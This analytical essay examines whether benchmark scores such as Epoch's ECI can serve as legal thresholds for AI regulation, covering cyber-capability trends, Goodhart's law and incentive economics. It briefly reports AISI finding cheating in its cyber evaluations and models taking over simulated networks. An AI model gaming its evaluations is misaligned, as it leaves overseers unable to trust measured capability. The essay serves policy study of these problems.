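In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. On Epoch AI's general index, the ECI, the month looks ordinary. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. A line fitted to the models that set records up to March 2026 predicts a record of 159.4 for 23 April, the day GPT-5.5 came out. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7. The Pro version scored 161.7, but its 90% interval, 159.0 to 164.9, includes the prediction. Claude Fable 5 raised the record to 162.5 in June, and the line reached that score by late July.

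The cyber results look different. AISI measures how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

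It is hard to say how far they exceeded them, because the tests were nearly too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, even though AISI had limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task. In a separate exercise, a newer version of Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. These networks were small and had no active defences.

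Evidence for the trend before April also comes from outside AISI. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, using a 50% success rate.

The general and cyber scales use different units, so a straight line on one can describe the same progress as an exponential curve on the other. Epoch AI says that when it launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon on software tasks measured by METR, a research non-profit. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to AISI's February estimate for cyber tasks. The steady rise of the ECI was therefore compatible with the rapid doubling of cyber horizons, but the jump above the cyber trend still needs explaining.

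One way to avoid the problem of units is to measure how many months ahead of its own trend each model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) does this with a separate cyber index, built from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can exploit a known software weakness.

| Model | General ECI (90% interval) | Against the general trend | Against the cyber trend (90% interval) |
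|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | about level | 3 months ahead (1–5) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | no public score | unknown | 7 months ahead (3–13) |

AISI's test results are among the inputs to the cyber index, so Epoch AI has not confirmed AISI's finding independently. AISI reported in July finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. AISI does not appear to have published a newer estimate of the trend, but it has since shown that raising the limit on computation changes how fast the frontier seems to move.

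The Mythos Preview row has no general score because Epoch AI's public list doesn't give one, apparently for lack of enough results on the general benchmarks. The model did have a score on Anthropic's private index, almost six points above the company's earlier trend. At the earlier slope of about 15 points a year, that is a lead of four to five months, well within the range for its cyber lead. Mythos Preview therefore did stand out on a general index that had enough data, and its cyber ability may have been only a little ahead of its general ability. GPT-5.5 is a clearer example of a model that was ordinary on the general scale but ahead of trend on the cyber scale.

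If a regulator had used Epoch's public index and set its threshold at 158.55, GPT-5.4 Pro's record score from March, GPT-5.5 would have exceeded that threshold by 0.12 points, with an uncertainty interval about five points wide. Mythos Preview would have had no score unless the regulator could order the missing tests. GPT-5.5 would have clearly exceeded a lower threshold, which may be enough for a general duty such as reporting serious incidents. But the score would not have shown that cyber risk in particular needed attention.

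### Does the scale have units?

A more basic objection is that "general capability" has no scale for measuring distances. Gregory Lewis's *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI scores with thermometer readings. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30. But if one pupil gets four out of ten in a mathematics test and another gets six, the second is probably better at mathematics, but the scores don't show that she is 50% better. Lewis accepts that benchmarks rank models in roughly the right order, but denies that they show how far apart the models are.

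Lewis argues that the ECI still has this problem, even though it converts percentages into points with a logistic curve, because the curve itself creates the distances. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes the step from 27% to 50% one unit and the step from 50% to 88% two units. Another S-shaped curve might fit the data about as well and give different distances. He considers this a minor problem in practice because ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple ranks, and any sensible curve would give similar overall results.

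Lewis is more worried that benchmarks and models develop together. Benchmark designers write tests that distinguish between current models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Models trained to reason at length arrived at about the same time. The faster rise in ECI scores since 2024 might therefore come partly from a change in the tests. His calculation can separate this change from improvement in the models only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, which he doubts. He calls his evidence for this explanation far from conclusive.

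Epoch AI maintains that the scale is linear, so that in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it, but concedes that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. The newer tests' emphasis on reasoning may also be justified. If advanced work does involve more multi-step reasoning, a general score should shift towards it as models improve. A commenter on Lewis's post replied more broadly that people have found ways to measure and predict in complex situations before.

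Much of this dispute matters less for a legal threshold, because a rule that covers every model scoring at least as high as GPT-4o depends only on the order of the scores. Stretching or squeezing the scale would leave the same nine models in the JRC table covered.

Anthropic's test for acceleration depends on the distances between scores because it divides one slope by another. If three models released a year apart score 130, 140 and 150, progress looks steady and the ratio of the slopes is 1. But if real capability doubles with every ten points, their capabilities are 1, 2 and 4, so the second year's gain is twice the first year's and the ratio is 2.

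Lewis also points out that the choice of tests can change the order of the models, and this can still affect a threshold. If Epoch added several difficult coding benchmarks, a model especially good at coding would rise relative to other models.

### Indexes for single domains

Lewis suggests replacing broad questions about capability with specific ones where possible. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, another post on the same forum, recommends tracking important milestones instead of combining them into one number. Epoch AI's domain-specific indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity partly do this. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160, but less well on other benchmarks.

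Epoch's indexes for individual fields can reveal a sudden jump in one field or a company's particular strength. They can't show whether AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in software engineering over several years, because Epoch scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. They also rest on fewer results, since a score requires only two benchmarks in the field, compared with four for the general index.

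The mathematics and software indexes reuse benchmarks from the general pool, but that pool contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 to calculate its cyber index. A regulator who uses the general score as a warning of cyber risk is therefore inferring cyber ability almost entirely from performance in other subjects.

Some of the added results come from developers' own reports, and the test rules differ. Epoch AI counts one attempt per task on most benchmarks, but on OpenAI's simulated networks a model passes if it succeeds at least once in sixteen attempts. A regulator would have to run the tests under one set of rules before basing duties on the result.

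Even an index for one field leaves things out. Attackers have to find a weakness in software and then exploit it. Epoch's cyber index mainly measures skill at exploiting weaknesses, because no public benchmark for finding them is still hard enough to separate the leading models. Indirect evidence about models' ability to find weaknesses is mixed. At 21 large organisations, records of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given some companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

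Someone also has to decide in advance which fields need an index. Epoch's documentation describes none for biology.

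## Why a score under pressure tracks capability less well

A general score misses some abilities even when nobody is trying to influence it. Once a law attaches duties to the score, the companies that build the models gain a reason to influence it, and the regulator starts using it to classify models. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which such pressures can make a measure stop tracking the goal it stands for. The paper's simplest model resembles a legal threshold, in that a regulator who can't observe the goal admits only cases whose measured value exceeds a cut-off.

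The "regressional" form of Goodhart's law comes from noise in the measure. The "extremal" form appears when values fall outside the range where the correlation was observed. In the "causal" form, someone changes the measure without changing what normally drives it, and in the "adversarial" form, someone with different aims exploits the measure on purpose.

### Selection on noise

A test result reflects both capability and error, such as lucky guesses or a question format that happens to suit one model. A regulator who selects high scorers therefore selects models that got lucky along with capable ones.

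The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let a model's score be its capability plus an error, with both measured from the average of all models. Suppose that capability has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 80, and error has a variance of 20. If the two are independent, their variances add up, so the score has a variance of 100, of which capability supplies 80%. If both also follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then

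**Expected capability = 80 / (80 + 20) × score**

Suppose capability has a variance of 80 across models and the score's error has a variance of 20. Capability then accounts for 80/100 of the variance in scores, so a model that scores 10 points above the mean is on average 8 points above it in capability. If the error variance rises to 80, the fraction falls to 80/160, and a model with the same score is on average only 5 points above the mean in capability.

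The same assumptions show what happens to a law with its threshold at 10:

| | Error variance 20 | Error variance 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average capability of models that score exactly 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Range that contains 95% of those models | 0 to 16 | −7 to 17 |
| Share of all models that score above 10 | 16% | 21% |
| Average capability of models that score above 10 | 12.2 | 8.6 |

With the larger error, the law covers more models, and the average model it covers is less capable than the threshold suggests.

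Without normality, 0.8 is still the slope of the best straight-line prediction, but the true average may follow a curve. Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because developers of strong models may inflate their scores more or less than others do. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give the ratio for correlated normal variables. In this example it becomes (80 + c) / (100 + 2c), where c is the covariance of capability and error (positive when they rise together).

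If stronger models have more inflated scores (c = 20), a score of 10 indicates a capability of 7.1, and the correlation between score and capability rises from 0.89 to 0.94. If weaker models have more inflated scores (c = −20), a score of 10 indicates a capability of 10, but the correlation falls slightly, from 0.89 to 0.87. Scores can therefore overstate the capability of the best models and still rank models more accurately, and ranking is what matters when the threshold is a reference model's score.

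Manheim and Garrabrant say that this form is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows the two variances can correct for it by discounting the score. But applying the same discount to every model leaves their order unchanged, so it can't alter which models score above the reference model. The regulator also has to know the current error variance. If the regulator keeps multiplying scores by 0.8 after the right fraction has dropped to 0.5, a model with a score of 10 will be overestimated by 3 points.

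*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this doesn't feel like what Goodhart's original law was about. The objection has some merit, because a high score overstates capability on average even if no developer is responding to legal pressure. Legal pressure makes the overstatement worse when it increases the error, as in the step from 20 to 80.

### Outside the observed range

The JRC weights come from a table in which the highest composite score is 3.11, but a model with perfect results on all four tests would score 4.90. Future models are likely to score between these two values, and the table contains no evidence about what such scores mean.

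A correlation can fail at scores above those of existing models because the regulator approximated a curve with a straight line. Suppose that among existing models, which score up to 80% on short programming exercises, each extra point goes with one extra point of ability on real projects. Above 80%, developers gain points mostly by removing rare slips, and each point goes with only a quarter of a point of ability. A regulator who extends the old line from 80% to 96% expects ability to rise by 16 points, but it rises by only 4. This error can occur without any cheating, even if the line fitted the earlier models very well.

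The instrument may also fail at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so the usual relation between measured wind speed and storm damage no longer holds. A saturated benchmark has much the same defect because it can't measure ability above its ceiling.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, connect this with growing error. They write a benchmark score as the sum of a model's true quality, a systematic bias, and random noise divided by the benchmark's validity, their term for how well its questions separate the leading models. In their model, a question separates best when its difficulty is close to the ability of those models, so a fixed set of questions loses validity as models improve, and the noise grows. Halving the validity doubles the noise and quadruples its variance, which alone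 would raise the variance from 20 to 80. Esposito and Zhang assume this equation to make the argument precise and don't estimate it from benchmark data.

A benchmark's overall reliability can hide lower reliability for the most capable models, which are the ones the law is mainly about. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) defines reliability as the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores, which was 0.8 in the earlier calculation. It points out that a benchmark might report a reliability of 0.92 overall but fall below 0.80 for these models, because its questions are too easy for them.

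*Embedded Agency* describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate than simple noise, because it involves extrapolation and the change can be sharp, with little or no warning. A regulator can estimate noise by repeating a test, but repetition won't show where the relationship between score and capability changes if no existing model has reached that point.

### Moving the score without the ability

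Among existing models, mathematics and programming scores probably rise together because they have shared causes, such as more computation and better training data. A developer that improves these inputs will usually raise both scores, but one that trains its model heavily on mathematics competition problems may raise only the mathematics score. In the JRC formula, a gain of ten percentage points on MATH-level-5 adds 0.23 to the composite score, whether or not the model's other abilities improve. That is over four times the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o.

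Manheim and Garrabrant give a less obvious example than teaching to the test. They imagine a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests both rise, but they probably become less correlated, because pupils no longer differ in a skill that used to help the same pupils on both tests. The remaining differences in scores have other causes.

Something similar could happen without narrow training. If the leading developers adopt the same successful methods, their models may become both more capable and more alike. If the variance of capability among these models shrinks from 80 to 20 while the error variance stays at 20, error makes up half of the variance in their scores, up from a fifth. The score is then worse at distinguishing the models, even though every model has improved.

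Some ways of raising a score make it more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 ran out of tokens in the JRC tests. A higher limit would have raised its score without any change to the model, and the score would have been closer to the model's real ability. The regulator therefore needs to know why a score rose, because a score can also rise when the measurement becomes less accurate.

A regulator can also disturb the relation between score and capability. Manheim and Garrabrant describe someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they change the wind. A legal threshold could likewise change which models companies choose to build.

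### Deliberate exploitation

According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant use the story as a model of how an incentive can give people a reason to look for new ways to raise a measure. If no developer trained on copies of the test questions while the regulator was collecting data, the regulator can't use those data to estimate how much such training would raise a score.

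A company can exploit a benchmark without changing how its model works, by producing several versions and submitting the one with the most convenient score. Suppose ten versions are equally capable and their scores have independent errors with a variance of 20. On average, the highest score will be about 6.9 points above the versions' true capability, and the lowest will be 6.9 points below it. The company can advertise the highest score to impress customers, or submit the lowest to avoid regulatory duties, so that a model 10 points above average in capability appears to be about 3 points above. The motive to score low is peculiar to the regulatory use of benchmarks, since nearly everyone in a ranking wants to score high.

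Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a version with no reward. An agent that knows which measure the regulator will use can choose its actions so that the regulator's later selection serves the agent's goal. They consider this the case closest to Campbell's law.

A separate "adversarial" category has a practical use because a company, unlike ordinary noise, may respond to a regulator's rule change by searching for another way round the rules. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the category is too broad to be very useful. The category does overlap with the others, since an exploiter works by adding noise, pushing a measure to extremes or changing it directly.

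### What averaging can and cannot do

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several measures of the same goal could weaken Goodhart's law, because averaging reduces variance. This argument for a composite score holds as long as the measures' errors are independent.

Suppose that capability has a variance of 80 and that each of four tests measures it with an error variance of 80. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the four tests has an error variance of 80/4 = 20. An average score 10 points above the mean then indicates a capability 8 points above the mean, whereas the same score on a single test would indicate 5. If the same pressure shifts all four errors by the same amount, they don't cancel, and the error variance of the average is still 80.

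Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. For n tests whose errors have a correlation r with one another, the error variance of the average is

**80 × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n**

Four tests then give these results:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Capability indicated by a score of 10 | PC1's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8.0 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 6.2 | 81% |
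| 1 | 80 | 5.0 | 100% |

Adding tests reduces error only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.5, forty tests would still leave an error variance of 41, and no number of tests would bring it below 40.

The last column shows a problem for anyone who relies on principal component analysis. PC1 captures whatever the tests have in common, so it can't separate shared capability from shared inflation. As inflation spreads across the tests, their scores become more correlated and PC1 accounts for more of the variance. This makes the composite score look like a better measure of capability when it is becoming a worse one. In the JRC table, PC1 accounts for 69% of the variance, but that figure alone can't be used to determine how much of the correlation comes from capability.

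Truong and Koyejo make the same point about AI systems that grade other systems' answers. Averaging three independent judges cuts the random error variance to a third. But if all three score long answers too high, they will agree on the wrong scores. Classical test theory, the standard account of error in educational tests, counts such a consistent bias as part of the "true" score, so high reliability can't rule it out.

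A composite score offers good protection when only one test is compromised. If the error variance on one of the four tests rises from 80 to 320 and all errors remain independent, the average has an error variance of 35. An average score of 10 still indicates a capability of 7, whereas a 10 on the compromised test alone would indicate only 2. An inflated result is also easier to notice when it is inconsistent with three other tests.

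A regulator therefore needs to consider which pressures affect all the tests it has chosen. All four JRC benchmarks set short, self-contained problems with answers that a program can check, so training on problems like these could plausibly raise all four scores. Adding a fifth benchmark of the same kind would do little about that, whereas scores on a long task that requires tools might be inflated in different ways.

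### When more pressure does harm

In the calculations so far, a higher score always indicates higher capability, even if the difference is smaller than it looks. Whether this still holds at the top of the scale depends on how common very large errors are.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse a measure that equals a goal plus an error, which is independent of the goal in most of their results. They examine whether the measure and the goal stay correlated within ever smaller groups of top scorers. This depends on the tails of the distributions of the goal and the error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

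Large errors become rare very quickly in a normal distribution. An error of more than four standard deviations is about 700 times as rare as one of more than two. Under a power law, which has heavier tails, an error of at least twice a given size may be only eight times as rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that with such heavy tails, when the sum of two independent quantities is very large, typically one of them is extreme, rather than both being fairly large. A very high score is then mostly a sign of a very large error.

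El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal among top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail than a normal one, selection eventually stops bringing any further benefit. Beyond that point, the regulator learns nothing more about the goal from a higher score, though the higher score does no harm.

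When capability is bounded and the error in the score follows a power law, capability and score can be negatively correlated among the top scorers. Suppose capability ranges from 0 to 1, a model's score is its capability plus an error, and passing requires a score of at least 10. Suppose also that doubling an error makes it eight times as rare, in which case errors of at least a given size average one and a half times that size. A model with a capability of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, so models like it that pass have an average error, and an average score, of 15. A model with a capability of 1 needs an error of only 9, so those that pass have an average error of 13.5 and an average score of 14.5. Among the models that pass, the less capable ones therefore score higher on average.

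El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about half of the candidates may be counterproductive. Even at a correlation of 0.99, the minimum is 14%. In the JRC example, nine of 33 models (27%) reach the threshold. Under the same rule, selecting that share would require a correlation of about 0.965 between the composite score and the target capability, and nobody has shown that the correlation is that high.

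El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly past content shapes a user's stated preferences. The measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The version that scores highest on the measure scores 986 on the goal, while the best available version scores 56,539. They say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a high overall correlation does not guarantee that the top scorer on the measure does well on the goal.

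The theorems don't carry over directly to benchmark percentages, because a score capped at 100 limits how large the errors can be. Within that limit, occasional huge errors among many small ones could still do similar damage. Llama 2 7B's suspect mathematics result in the JRC table is the sort of error a heavy tail produces, but a table of 33 models is too small to establish the shape of the distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi list the study of real tails as future work.

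Their results also include an exception to the rule that heavier tails are worse. In one example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and more selection drives the goal towards its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. How error depends on capability can therefore matter as much as how large the errors get.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a different source of harm, a proxy that includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. Resources are limited, so past some point an agent pursuing the proxy can improve the included attributes only at the expense of the others.

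Their illustration is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean that their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with 7.1 each for diversity and well-being and zero for the other two, a total of 14.1. An agent that maximizes a proxy counting only revenue and engagement at first raises the total value, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy is then only 10 and can still rise, so the agent continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the others are at zero. At that point the proxy has reached its maximum of 14.1, and the total value has fallen back to 14.1.

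If the omitted attributes can fall further, so can the total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, the total eventually falls below any chosen level. The agent must pursue the proxy to its limit, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Moving too far in any direction must also lead to an impossible or undesirable state, a requirement they express mathematically as compactness. The result holds for any proxy that omits an attribute and rises with the attributes it includes.

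This theorem concerns harm to what people value, and a capability score could become inaccurate without causing any. The theorem is more relevant to Campbell's worry that an indicator distorts the activity it is meant to measure, for instance if developers neglect reliability to gain points. Even a complete list of attributes would not remove the danger, since *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds that a proxy can be harmful even when it includes everything people care about.

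### When a proxy stays useful

Under the same mathematics, pressure sometimes does little damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi call Goodhart's law "benign" when the correlation among top scorers fades but the goal keeps rising with the measure. They prove that this happens when the goal and the error are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if both follow power laws and the error has the thinner tail, the correlation among the very highest scorers approaches 1, and extreme scores come mostly from extreme capability.

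Even when the error has the thicker tail, the damage may appear only under extreme selection. In one of their examples with two power laws, the average value of the goal starts to fall only when selection reaches about the top one in four million. A regulator with a few hundred models can't be that selective, though a developer searching automatically through many variants might get closer.

Incentives can also improve a score's accuracy, because developers may respond by building better models. The result of the first calculation depends on the ratio of the two variances. If error variance rises from 20 to 80 but the variance of capability rises from 80 to 320, a score of 10 still indicates a capability of 8, so the score is no less informative than before.

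Limited pressure also helps. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds that an imperfect proxy can still improve on present outcomes if the agent pursuing it is not too capable, a result it calls "Goldilocks' Law". In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, stopping the system at 5 for each attribute would have given the full benefit of the proxy and none of the harm.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" describes two ways to make optimizing a proxy produce real gains. If the agent holds fixed every attribute the proxy omits, any gain on a suitably designed proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange without a complete list of the omitted attributes. Alternatively, people can keep changing the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the agent wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to react. The JRC experts' plan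 to revise their benchmarks every six months follows a similar logic, but the paper's theorem doesn't show that six months is fast enough.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also denies that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse. It concludes that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressures it will face. This is hard to do for a capability score before the law is in force, because the pressure begins with the law. A regulator could compare newly released models' scores with their results on tests the developers haven't seen, both before and after the duties take effect. If the gap between scores and test results grows mainly among models near the threshold, the law is a likely cause.

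## How weights and the aggregation rule steer effort

The formula behind a composite score determines how much developers can raise the score by improving on each test. In the JRC formula, a gain of ten percentage points on GPQA-diamond adds 0.33 to the score, while the same gain on HumanEval adds 0.20. A gain on a test outside the formula adds nothing. Economists have studied how people respond to incentives of this kind, mostly in connection with pay.

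### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) considers an employer who wants several things from a worker and can measure some of them better than others. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking in favour of the basic skills on the test. Older models cannot represent the critics' concern because they give the worker only one task, so more reward just brings more effort. When there are several tasks, the reward also determines how workers divide their attention among them.

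The same reasoning applies to a developer whose model will get a composite score. Let b be what one point of the composite is worth to the developer, w the weight of a skill in the composite, and e the effort the developer puts into that skill, in units that each raise the test result by one point. Suppose the effort costs ½ce², so that each further point is harder to gain than the last, and a larger c means a more expensive skill. One more unit of effort then brings in b × w and costs c × e. The developer stops where the two are equal:

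**Effort on a skill = b × w / c**

Developers put their effort into skills that have a large weight and are easy to improve. The regulator's reasons for caring about a skill enter the formula only through its weight.

A fixed reward per point describes a public ranking fairly well, because every point may attract customers. Under a legal threshold, a point matters a great deal to a developer near the threshold and hardly at all to one far from it. Some developers will also want to stay below the threshold, which makes b negative.

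### An example with three skills

Suppose a regulator cares about three skills: short programming exercises, competition mathematics, and long software projects. Their true importance is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Long projects cost four times as much to improve, so the values of c are 1, 1 and 4. The regulator has one test for each skill and gives all three the same weight, one third. If a point is worth 12 to the developer, the formula gives these results:

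| | Equal weights | Weights equal to true importance |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on short exercises | 4 | 2.4 |
| Gain in mathematics | 4 | 2.4 |
| Gain on long projects | 1 | 1.8 |
| Rise in composite score | 3 | 2.04 |
| Rise in true value | 2.2 | 2.04 |
| Developer's total cost | 18 | 12.24 |

With equal weights, the score rises by 0.25b for any b, but the true value rises by only about 0.18b. Even though every gain is real and nobody has cheated, the score overstates progress by more than a third because the developer has put most of its effort into the skills that matter least to the regulator.

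With the correct weights (second column), score and true value rise by the same amount, but true value rises less than it does under equal weights. The correct weights shift reward from the skills that are easier to improve to the one that is harder, where the developer responds less, so it does less work overall. If b were larger, so that the developer again spent 18, the correct weights would raise true value by about 2.47, compared with 2.2 under equal weights.

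Much of b comes from customers and investors, so a regulator can't choose it freely. The total response to the score therefore matters as well as its direction. *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?* (Schnedler, 2008) shows that the best performance measure weights tasks by importance but tilts towards those the worker finds easy. In a working paper, Schnedler finds that a measure matching true importance is certain to beat an equally responsive one only if all tasks are equally difficult and work on one doesn't affect another. AI skills are unlikely to meet either condition.

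The economist George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that rewards based on anything other than the employer's real objective generally fall short of the ideal, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) described performance measures by their distortion and risk. Distortion is the mismatch between a measure's weights and the true importance of the tasks, and it depends on the angle between the vectors representing them. For equal weights and importance of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the cosine of that angle is 0.87. If all three skills are equally hard to improve, the square of the cosine, 0.76, is the share of the best possible net gain that equal weights can achieve. If the third is four times as hard to improve as each of the others, the share is 0.79.

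Risk is the noise discussed in the previous section, and reducing it can increase distortion. A regulator could quickly test a model on hundreds of short exercises and get a precise result. Long projects are closer to the work the regulator cares about, but each takes hours, so it can run only a few and the result is noisier.

### Skills that compete for resources

In the example, effort on one skill doesn't change how hard it is to improve another. Holmstrom and Milgrom focus on workers with limited attention, for whom more effort on one task makes every other task harder. Developers also have limited staff, computing power and time before a release.

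Suppose a developer already works on two skills for commercial reasons, and the score includes only the first. Each point of effort on one skill raises the cost of another point on that skill by one unit (c = 1) and on the other skill by half a unit. A reward of b then raises the first skill by 1.33b and lowers the second by 0.67b. The regulator still gains overall if it values the skills equally, but loses if it values the second three times as much as the first.

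Holmstrom and Milgrom give an extreme example in which the best reward is none. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time, but can't measure care or good advice. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides his attention. If he is offered a bonus for finishing on time, he puts all his attention into speed. A careless job is worthless to this homeowner, so any bonus makes things worse. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for tasks that compete with it. The result reverses if the tasks help each other. For example, if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, rewarding the teaching of basic skills is more worthwhile.

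Some evidence for the model comes from fast-food chains, which own about 30% of their restaurants and franchise the rest. A franchisee keeps at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically gets no bonus for sales or profit. In the model, the franchisee can safely have a strong incentive to sell because he also owns the long-term value of the business and won't neglect it, whereas the manager doesn't own that value and might neglect it. This pattern fits the model but doesn't test it, since the chains decide which restaurants to franchise.

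Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, shows that a firm does best to hire managers who personally care about the tasks it measures poorly. The firm can then reward the well-measured tasks strongly without causing managers to neglect the others. A regulator doesn't choose who develops AI, but a developer whose customers insist on good work in long projects has its own reason to keep improving at them, so the score will distort its choices less.

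Skills outside the score have a weight of zero, so the score gives no incentive to work on them. Likewise, Truong and Koyejo prove that a fixed, published set of AI benchmarks gives a developer no incentive to improve on anything else. They add that a leaderboard based on average scores encourages developers to specialise in easy benchmarks. One response is to measure more things. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* recommends that pay schemes reward every dimension of performance, but warns that more measures can make a scheme too complicated to understand and that working out a weight for each one costs money.

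### Preparation that adds no ability

All the gains so far have been real. Now suppose the developer can also raise its model's result on each test without improving the skill, for example by training on questions in exactly the same format. This preparation takes half as much effort as real improvement in the skills that are easier to improve, so its c is 0.5.

With the correct weights and b at 12, preparation adds 4.8 points to the developer's score on each of the first two tests and 14.4 points on the test of long projects. The composite score rises by 12.6 instead of 2.04, while the true value still rises by 2.04.

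Changing the weights can't solve this, because a larger weight on a test increases the reward for both real improvement and preparation. On the test of long projects, real improvement yields 0.6 × 12 / 4 = 1.8 points and preparation yields 0.6 × 12 / 0.5 = 14.4. Preparation yields eight times as much because it takes one-eighth of the effort, and that ratio is the same at any weight. To change it, the regulator has to make preparation harder or real improvement easier.

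In this example, the correct weights do worse than equal ones. Equal weights raise true value by 2.2, and the developer spends 66 on improvement and preparation combined. The correct weights raise it by 2.04, and the developer spends 75.6, because they put the largest reward on long projects, where preparation has the greatest cost advantage. With these particular costs, equal weights raise true value the most for a given amount of spending, but other costs would favor other weights. To set weights well, a regulator therefore needs to know how important each skill is, how expensive it is to improve, and how easily a developer can fake it.

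Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also allows for manipulation. If manipulation wastes resources, the employer should weaken the reward until the loss from manipulation balances the gain from real work. They mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

### Which weaknesses a rule forgives

A regulator also has to choose how to combine the results. Three common rules differ in their compensability, which is how much a high result on one component can make up for a low result on another.

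Under an arithmetic mean, a point gained on one test offsets a point lost on another, however weak the model already is on the test where it lost the point. Weighted sums such as the JRC formula also let gains offset losses, but not point for point. In that formula, a gain of ten points on MATH-level-5 makes up for a loss of seven on GPQA-diamond.

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four results. It depends on proportional changes, so a one-point gain raises the composite more where the model is weak. The minimum counts only the lowest result, so higher results elsewhere cannot make up for it.

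Three neighbouring models in the JRC table show how much the choice can matter. By our arithmetic, each rule puts a different one first:

| | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | **63.8%** | 63.5% | 61.9% |
| Geometric mean | 61.0% | **61.2%** | 59.9% |
| Minimum | 43.9% | 41.9% | **44.4%** |

With GPT-4o as the reference model, the arithmetic mean covers the same nine models as the JRC formula. The geometric mean adds Mistral Large, making ten. The minimum covers eleven models. It excludes Mistral Large but adds GPT-4o mini and Amazon's Nova Pro, which ties with GPT-4o.

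These differences are small. GPT-4o mini has the higher minimum because it answered one more question correctly out of 198 on GPQA-diamond.

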